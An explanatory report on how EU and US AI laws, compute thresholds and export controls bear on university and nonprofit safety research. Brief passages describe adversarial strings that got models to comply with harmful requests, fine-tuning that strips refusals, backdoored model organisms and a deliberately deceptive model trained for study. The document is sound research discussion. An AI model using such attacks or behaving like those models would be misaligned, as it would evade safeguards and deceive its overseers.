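# How AI regulatory thresholds affect academic and nonprofit safety research

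## Safety research outside the large companies and the laws it meets

AI safety researchers test artificial intelligence models for harmful behaviour, study how it arises and look for ways to reduce it. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, do much of this work, but university laboratories and nonprofits also do a good deal of it. These small research groups have no frontier model to sell, which gives their findings some independence, but they rely on others for most of the models they study.

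Since 2024 the European Union, three American states and the US federal government have adopted rules on advanced AI, written mainly with large companies in mind. Whether a rule also applies to a small group depends on its criterion, which may be the amount of computation used to build a model, the developer's revenue, the purpose of the work, the nationality of the person using the model, or the release of the model. A laboratory far too small to meet the first two criteria can still meet the others. A rule that doesn't apply to a laboratory can also disrupt its research by requiring a company to restrict a model that the laboratory's researchers are using.

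### What the research needs

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has many billions of them. To train a model, a developer feeds it examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, over and over across an enormous body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's commentary on a since-withdrawn US export rule, describes a compute threshold as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, and only indirectly what the model can do.

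Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It usually takes a small fraction of the original compute, so a group that could never pay to train a large model can often afford to fine-tune one.

How much a group can alter a model depends on the kind of access it has. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives outsiders access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's program send requests and receive the model's answers. The user cannot see the calculation behind those answers. Some companies also offer fine-tuning through the API, on their own machines and terms. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware, inspect its inner workings and change them. The developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

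The cheapest safety research is done by prompting a closed model. In an evaluation, researchers give the model a fixed set of tasks and score the results. In red teaming, they search for inputs that make it misbehave. For both, researchers need an account, a modest budget and terms of use that allow hostile prompts. They also need the model to stay available, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

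Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, generally needs the model's weights, as do many attacks. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, used open-weight models to compute odd-looking strings of characters. Adding such a string to a harmful request often got the models to comply. The same strings worked to some degree on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The project needed access to weights to find the flaw, and access to the commercial models to show that it affected widely used products.

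Other questions require training a model from scratch. For its Pythia project, EleutherAI, a nonprofit that grew out of a volunteer group, trained sixteen fairly small language models on the same data in the same order. It published the models along with 154 saved stages of each, so that others could study how abilities and faults develop during training. Such work uses very little compute by industry standards, and its value depends almost entirely on publication.

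Pre-release access is the hardest to get, because only the developer can grant it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see how well they could carry out long tasks on their own. Such an evaluator can report a danger while the developer still has time to act on it, but works on the developer's terms, often under confidentiality.

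Few projects involve only one of these kinds of work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025), a position paper from the University of Tübingen, describes the usual cycle. Researchers download code, models and data, adapt them, train and test the result, write a paper, and upload their own code, models and data to public repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The large machine-learning conferences encourage this upload, which gives other groups material for new projects. In legal terms, the upload may also be the first time the work leaves the laboratory.

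### Developer, user and outside evaluator

An AI law can affect a small research group that develops a model, uses someone else's model, or evaluates a model that another organisation is about to release or already sells.

A group's legal duties as a developer depend on what it made and what it did with the result. The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a free supply can qualify. Wernick and Meding argue that offering a download or cloud access could in principle be enough, and that even a demonstration on a project's website can count as an AI system. They also quote the European Commission's contrary assurance that the Act does not apply to research, testing and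 development before a product reaches the market. Much of the disagreement is about whether uploading a model is part of the research or comes after it. Wernick and Meding base their argument on the Act's wording, and they wrote before enforcement began for its rules on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

The American state laws use a simpler test for developers, which starts with the size of the training run. The run must exceed 10^26 operations, far more than ordinary academic training uses.

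The law mostly affects research groups that use a company's model indirectly, because the duties fall on the company that runs the model, and the company decides how to meet them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals. The company responded by shutting off access for every customer, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. A university could therefore lose access without breaking a rule or even being subject to one. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

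Users do have some duties. The EU's newest prohibitions cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and they also apply to a deployer (the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system) that uses a system to produce such material.

Outside evaluators need things that ordinary customers do not get, such as early access, fewer safety filters, or internal documents. The law can help by giving outsiders a right to inspect or by protecting those who do, but so far it does so only in some cases. According to the recitals explaining the EU's new prohibitions, red teaming and evaluation to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material can be legitimate where national law provides a defence. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year but lets them choose the auditor.

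At the federal level, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary scheme of vetted access, open only to approved organisations. Developers may show their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them, and may choose those partners together with the government. The stated purposes of the partners' early access are secure innovation and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Safety research could fit under either, though the order does not mention it. The order's section on frontier models mentions researchers only as people with whom agencies may share test results "as appropriate".

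A team can be a user, a developer and an evaluator in the course of one project. Suppose a university team prompts a closed model and finds that it gives dangerous advice when a user writes in a certain style. At this stage the team is a user. To find the cause, it fine-tunes an open-weight model until that model shows the same fault, then uploads the altered weights with its paper. Now it may be a developer. The company reads the paper and invites the team to test its next model before release, which makes the team an evaluator. The legal questions change at each stage, even though the team's members and purpose stay the same. An exemption from a developer's paperwork does not entitle the team to an API account, and a company's promise of early access does not determine whether the team may publish weights in the EU.

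### Legal instruments and dates

A threshold is a measured value above which a duty begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that all three state laws combine a compute threshold with a threshold of $500 million in annual gross revenue for the heavier duties. Executive Order 14409 instead relies on classified tests of a model's ability in cyberattack and defence, so an outsider cannot work out in advance whether a model will meet the threshold.

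Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a requirement to get a government licence before developing, publishing or releasing AI models. In the United States, licensing requirements for AI come mainly from export law.

An export control restricts the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. It can apply even when nothing crosses a border. In American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". Wiley Rein's alert on the newest American rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains the older practice. The Commerce Department had long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, but not remote use of software on an American server, so long as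 the user received no code, licence key or controlled technology. For research groups, this meant that downloading a model's weights from abroad involved an export, while prompting the model through an API did not. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as an unprecedented extension of the controls to access itself. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it remains unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt.

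A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information or report it to an authority. In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The state laws require transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that California's law lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold most of the technical knowledge, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. Such a duty would burden a small group that counted as a developer, but it may give evaluators information that no company had previously released.

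The state laws closely resemble one another, but Illinois requires a yearly audit, which California and New York do not, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's RAISE Act covers models that developers build, deploy or operate in the state, according to another Wiley Rein alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It is hard to say how long the three laws will last in their present form. Illinois enacted its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and the law firm Alston & Bird expected a federal challenge to the growing patchwork of state rules.

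All the rules of the EU's AI Act were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the dates of the latest US export rule. The regimes stood as follows on 5 December 2026.

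| Regime | Status | Start dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, applying in stages | Entry into force 1 August 2024; first prohibitions 2 February 2025; duties for general-purpose models 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; further prohibitions 2 December 2026; high-risk systems 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Alston & Bird |
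| New York RAISE Act | Signed and amended, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| US export rules | Interim final rule in force, open to comment until 19 January 2027 | 19 November 2026 | Morrison Foerster |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; framework for developers voluntary | 2 June 2026 | White House |

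The export date is that of the newest amendment to a much older body of regulations. The amendment mainly concerns advanced chips and the data centres that rent out their computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster note that it also removed the separate export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the next administration declined to enforce.

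## Training-compute thresholds: which groups count as regulated developers

The EU and the three American states all use training compute to determine which developers they regulate, but their thresholds differ widely. The European Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the lower EU threshold. A nonprofit can therefore be a regulated developer in the EU while using far too little compute to be one in California.

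### Estimating training compute

A research group can work out roughly where it stands before it trains anything. For the commonest type of language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.

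A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (7×10^9) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^22 FLOP, just below the lowest threshold. The largest of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 12 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took roughly 2.2×10^22. A model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^24, twelve times the lower EU threshold. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released a model of about that size, OLMo 2 32B, in 2025. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus the same year. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens with a national supercomputer. By the formula, that took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

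A group that knows its hardware better than its data can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

For the systemic-risk threshold, developers must count the compute used for the main training run, for fine-tuning, and for generating synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Evaluation and red teaming do not count, so a safety team can test a model without bringing it closer to the threshold. Exploratory experiments run only to learn something do not count either.

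### The EU thresholds

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no compute figure and depends instead on "significant generality", which a developer cannot determine from a training log. The Commission therefore added an "indicative criterion" in its July 2025 guidelines. It considers a model general-purpose if training used more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

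The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer spent 10^24 FLOP on it. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks well. The 7-billion-parameter model is therefore probably, but not certainly, outside the rules. Under Recital 98, part of the explanatory text at the head of the Act, a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general, which suggests that the rules do cover it. The Commission responds that such models typically take about 10^23 FLOP to train, yet one of the eight models it used to justify the figure has 3.8 billion parameters and took only 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority,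 as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

Models from small research groups influenced the choice of 10^23 FLOP as the threshold. The Commission's April 2025 draft set it at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The two largest Pythia models would have exceeded that. Several of the reference models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which had trained them purely for research. The Commission explains in a footnote to the final guidelines that it raised the threshold because it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

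The European Commission raised the training-compute threshold for everyone and did not exempt academic or nonprofit groups from it. A nonprofit that trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens passes 10^23 FLOP just as a company would. If its release counts as placing the model on the market, the nonprofit takes on a provider's duties, chiefly documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Open-source releases get some relief from these duties.

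The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the threshold is presumed to have them. Its provider can contest the presumption, but must supply the evidence, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

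The Act obliges the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated in July 2026, still has the old figure. Raising it would relieve some European companies but affect hardly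 any small research groups, apart from the occasional university consortium with a supercomputer.

### Changing someone else's model

Far more groups fine-tune models than train them from scratch, so thousands of laboratories could become providers if every altered model counted as a new one. The Commission avoids this by treating whoever modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

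If fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, its compute can be compared with that of the original training by token count alone. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is 5 trillion tokens of fine-tuning, or 2.1×10^24 FLOP. A laboratory that fine-tunes this model on a billion tokens uses 4.2×10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the limit.

Companies often don't disclose the original model's training compute. A laboratory that doesn't know this figure and cannot estimate it may instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Even the smaller number is about 80 times the compute used by the laboratory in the example.

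The one-third rule is only indicative, which matters especially to safety researchers. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A team studying how easily safeguards can be removed may fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. This takes very little compute but may change the model's risk substantially. The team is not a provider under the one-third rule, and the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A strict reader of the underlying test could still conclude that the team is a provider, particularly if it published the weights.

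Researchers can merge the weights of several open-weight models with almost no computation. For the systemic-risk threshold, however, the Commission adds up the compute used to train all the original models, so merging two models trained with 6.3×10^24 FLOP each would produce one counted at 1.26×10^25, above the threshold. The one-third rule should protect a laboratory that merges them, since merging takes so little compute, but the guidelines do not work through this case.

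### The American threshold

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report models above it to the government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had its own compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains that the bill also had a threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3×10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, while fine-tuning with fewer operations would have produced only a "derivative".

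California's current law has no such second figure. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one with broad training data, a general design and many possible uses. A "frontier developer" has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

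New York's law originally included a $100 million test for the cost of compute and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the state dropped both provisions in March 2026 in favour of California's language, which Illinois also matches.

The revenue test matters only to a developer that has already passed 10^26 operations. A nonprofit without revenue that trained such a model would be a frontier developer, with the lighter set of duties. A grant from a rich company would not change this, because California defines affiliation by control. A large research university that trained such a model could face the heavier duties unless the state exempted it, since its income from tuition, hospitals and grants can be many times the $500 million threshold.

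Groups that fine-tune an existing model are harder to classify. Suppose a company trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a university laboratory then fine-tunes it with another 4.2×10^20. The altered model is still a frontier model, because subdivision (i) of California's definitions counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. The laboratory has also trained the model, in the ordinary sense of the word. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* paraphrases frontier developers as entities that "trained or initiated the training" of such models, and on that wording alone the laboratory might well be one.

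The full definition, in subdivision (h), also requires the person to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the specification in subdivision (i). The laboratory used about 1/240,000 of that amount. The original run, which would bring the total to just over 2×10^26, should not count toward the laboratory's use, because the company carried out that run and the condition concerns what "the person has used". The specification's inclusion of all training stages makes better sense as a way to stop a developer from splitting its own training into pieces that each stay below 10^26.

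Other parts of the law support this narrower reading. Its findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that "frontier developer" applies to those "who are themselves at the frontier". The laboratory is therefore very probably not a frontier developer, though a sentence in the law about fine-tuning by outsiders would have settled the question.

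### What it costs to reach a threshold

These numbers are easier to grasp in dollars than in exponents. The Commission puts the peak speed of the H100, a widely used AI chip, at 9.89×10^14 operations per second. In practice, a training run might reach 40% of that, or about 4×10^14. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the thresholds and examples correspond to the following costs.

| Threshold or training run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
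|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 4.2×10^20 | 290 | $580 |
| Training 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4×10^22 | 58,000 | $117,000 |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| Training 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens | 1.2×10^24 | 800,000 | $1.6 million |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million |
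| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million |

These sums cover one successful run and exclude salaries, failed attempts and data. On eight chips, a group would need about a year to reach 10^23 FLOP, a century to reach 10^25 and a thousand years to reach 10^26. A good research grant could pay for the 10^23 run. Exceeding the one-third threshold can cost even less. The smallest model among the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3×10^23 FLOP, so a group could exceed a third of that for about $60,000. But it would need 12 trillion tokens of text, more than any ordinary fine-tuning project uses.

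Surveys suggest that most academics work on a much smaller scale. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their hardware. Most had access to a handful of chips, and few had the newest ones. The team also worked out that four chips could reproduce Pythia's one-billion-parameter model in 18 days. By the formula above, that run takes about 1.8×10^21 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the lowest EU threshold.

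An older and larger survey suggests the shortage is less serious. For *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and industry, who rated skilled people as more important to their best projects than large amounts of compute. Access to chips may matter less to a university group than its distance from the thresholds suggests, at least for the questions it chooses to study. Neither survey measured training runs in FLOP, and neither provides much information about the few groups with time on a national supercomputer, which are the most likely to cross a threshold.

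### Do compute thresholds spare small groups?

Defenders of compute thresholds count protecting small groups among the thresholds' main merits. They argue that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and that training at that scale costs more than a small group can raise. They add that a developer can count the operations in advance, so a small group can learn at almost no expense that the law does not apply to it. In their view, legislators can then concentrate on the dangerous models and leave universities alone.

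The link between compute and danger has attracted the most criticism. It rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute, data and parameters increase. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance rose sharply at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the tests' scoring methods. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which supports thresholds, treats compute as a reasonable guide to a model's basic abilities but not to any particular harm.

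Training compute also becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities over time. According to estimates in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 after about two and a half years. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, adds that distillation can pass on much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, and that newer reasoning models do much of their computing after training, when they answer questions. Two models with the same abilities may therefore fall under different rules.

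In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) compared benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, fraudulent email, voice cloning and faked images, and found that ten V100 chips, which are several generations old, would have been enough for any of them. Puri concedes that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that small models might not be good enough for every campaign.

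This evidence against the present thresholds is weaker than it looks. Fraud and faked images are real harms, but California's law is about catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article from autumn 2024, accepts that thresholds are no use against sexual images made without consent or against racial bias. Its argument is about abilities that no model has yet, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, which are likely to appear first in the largest models even if small ones acquire them later. The threshold only determines which models should be tested, and any restrictions would depend on the results. To cover models that are dangerous because of long reasoning, legislators could also count other kinds of compute.

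That reply works when a dangerous ability first appears, but it is much weaker once the ability has spread to models that a laboratory or a criminal can run on a few chips. The *Transformer* article explicitly leaves that problem aside.

In a separate dispute over cost, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article from spring 2024, argues that a fixed threshold will cover more and more of the industry as chips improve. It describes a scenario in which universities pool their clusters to train larger models. The number of models above the American threshold of 10^26 is certainly growing. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

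The number of models above the threshold may grow without including more academic ones. Computing would have to become a thousand times cheaper for a 10^26 FLOP run to cost what a 10^23 FLOP run costs today, which would take about twenty years if prices halved every two years. Falling costs are therefore a distant concern for small groups under the American laws. In the EU, they already affect nonprofits that release mid-sized models, and each fall in price means more universities can afford a 10^23 FLOP run.

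For a small group, probably the strongest point in favour of compute thresholds is that it can know in advance whether it will be regulated. The obvious alternative is to regulate models by what they can do, and the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition on that basis. Someone would then have to test each model to find out whether the law applied. *Transformer* points out that such tests are slow and expensive, and that running them on every new model would hurt startups most. A university laboratory has even less money for them. Other possible triggers, such as the number of users, become known only after release. The EU's guidelines make its threshold slightly less certain by allowing exceptions on both sides of 10^23, but a group can still mostly work out its status with one multiplication.

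If legislators raise the thresholds as the largest models grow, small groups will stay well below them. Research is at risk if legislators instead set a threshold low enough to include small but capable models. Puri compared the harmful campaigns with ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, and every ordinary task needed more compute than the campaigns did. The comparison concerns limits on access to computing power, such as export controls, more than training thresholds. But a training threshold low enough to cover the models that worry Puri would also cover a great deal of academic work.

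### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who writes *Hyperdimensional*, later developed an alternative with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they proposed regulating large AI companies rather than individual models. The law might apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a set level. It would cover their conduct as a whole, including their use of models they never release.

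Most small research groups would benefit from this. A nonprofit could release a 32-billion-parameter model, or a much larger one once computing became cheap enough, without becoming a regulated developer. No laboratory would have to calculate what fraction of the original compute its fine-tuning had used. The $500 million revenue test in the state laws already partly has this effect, but it applies only to developers that have passed 10^26 operations. The EU's compute thresholds have no revenue test, so the same presumption applies to a nonprofit and a multinational with the same model.

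Spending is a better test than revenue for catching a young company that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. Neither test would catch a small firm that distils a dangerous model from a large one. A spending test would also have to define whose spending counts. If the whole university is the developer, the total might include AI research spending by dozens of unrelated laboratories and the cost of a shared supercomputer.

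## The EU exemption for scientific research

Compute thresholds apply to a model whether a university or a company trains it. The AI Act has two exemptions for research, both in Article 2, which sets out the law's scope. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is released, whoever does the work.

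A group needs these exclusions only for work that the Act would otherwise regulate. Most of the Act's duties concern practices that Article 5 prohibits, general-purpose models on the market, and "high-risk" systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as recruitment, school grading, policing or medical care. Wernick and Meding acknowledge that research on other kinds of AI needs no exemption. Much safety research concerns these other kinds of AI.

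### The wording of Articles 2(6) and 2(8)

Under Article 2(6), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems or models that were specifically developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Their output is also exempt. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the article as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

The first condition concerns why the system was built, and the second concerns how it is used. A group must meet both, which causes problems when plans change. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, give the example of developers who set out to build a tool for screening patients but then use it only for research on medical images. On a literal reading, they lose the exemption, although nobody used the tool on a patient. Meszaros and colleagues consider this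 result illogical and class the case as unclear.

Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the maker's own use in the EU. A laboratory does this when it starts using a finished system or hands it to a research partner. The definition mentions only systems, so it is unclear how a model on its own could be put into service, as Article 2(6) seems to imply it can. Article 2(6) also doesn't mention placing on the market, and Wernick and Meding conclude that the exemption may not extend to publication.

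Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption applies whatever the purpose of the work, so it covers a company developing a product as well as a university. Researchers must still obey other EU law, such as data protection law, and the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

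If a laboratory builds a program to sort interview transcripts, Article 2(8) exempts its work while it builds and tests the program. Once the laboratory uses the finished program in a study, it must rely on Article 2(6) for the exemption.

### What counts as scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research, and Meszaros and colleagues note that EU law has no common definition of it. The best clue is in Recital 25, which contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. Product-oriented research gets only the temporary protection of Article 2(8).

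*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the frontier-model evaluator Apollo Research, draws on a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research on a substance takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne a year, while product-oriented research includes work such as scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo derives criteria of scale and purpose from this distinction. Under these criteria, scientific research on AI would take place at laboratory scale and would not aim to improve products, capabilities or the process of training models.

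Pistillo tentatively counts interpretability and the study of "model organisms", both staples of safety research, as scientific by this standard. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. In one such experiment, researchers gave models a backdoor and checked whether safety training removed it.

Pistillo's example of product-oriented research is a training pipeline that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to patch vulnerabilities in current AI systems. This example is more awkward because reducing harmful behaviour in existing models is a large part of safety research. A university group that devised a better way to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests might therefore be doing product-oriented research, even though it had no product.

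Scale is a hard criterion to transfer from chemicals to AI. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is plainly a scientific instrument despite its size. The recital on research in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention scale, and it includes applied research, technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is the more useful criterion, but Pistillo concedes that it is blurred too, because a general discovery about neural networks may later be used to build a new model.

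### General-purpose models and the force of recitals

General-purpose models have their own research exception. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their makers place them on the market. A nonprofit that trains a 32-billion-parameter model and keeps it in the laboratory therefore has none of a provider's duties, even though the model's training compute is well above the Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion.

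The simpler reading of Articles 2(6) and 2(8) is that they also apply to general-purpose models, since both refer to "AI models" and Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as a type of AI model. Wernick and Meding doubt this because neither paragraph mentions general-purpose models by name.

Two recitals also cover the research exemption, and in places they describe it more broadly than the articles do. Under Recital 109, people who develop or use models for scientific research need not comply with the duties for general-purpose models. The recital does not require science to be the sole purpose, and using a model without developing one seems to be enough to qualify.

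A research group cannot safely rely on that sentence because it is in a recital. EU legislation must state its reasons, which it does in the recitals, and it sets out its rules in the articles. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret an unclear article but does not let them override one. Pistillo cites seven of its judgments on the point and concludes that reading Recital 109 as waiving the conditions of Article 2(6) would conflict with EU law. The recital could still help a university persuade a court to read a vague term in its favour.

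Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. A laboratory that gave its staff a chat interface to the 32-billion-parameter model might thus become a provider without releasing anything. However, most laboratory use should qualify for an exception in the same recital, which lifts the duties from a model that its maker uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

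### Applying the exclusions to research projects

A university that runs an experiment on a commercial model does not qualify under Article 2(6), even if its use is purely scientific, because the company developed the model to sell it. Meszaros and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a university that buys a commercial cancer-diagnosis system and uses it only for research. Article 2(8) does not apply either, because the system is already on the market.

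A university that uses an ordinary chatbot in an experiment is a deployer under the Act, but it has few duties. One is to support its staff's understanding of AI ("AI literacy"). The July 2026 amendments softened this duty, and organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a sufficient level. The duties become serious only if the experiment involves a high-risk system or a prohibited practice.

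The result may differ if the university builds its own research tool around the commercial model. Article 2(6) refers to AI systems "or" AI models, and Pistillo suggests that a system built specifically for science could be exempt even if the model inside it is not, though the question is still open.

A laboratory that trains a small, deliberately misaligned model for internal study, such as one that lies about its goals, has a much stronger claim to the research exemption because it built the model for science and uses it for nothing else. If the model never leaves the laboratory, Article 2(8) probably applies too. Such a model is also unlikely to belong to any regulated category. Pistillo's chemical analogy fits this case well, since the researchers have created something harmful and kept it under controlled conditions.

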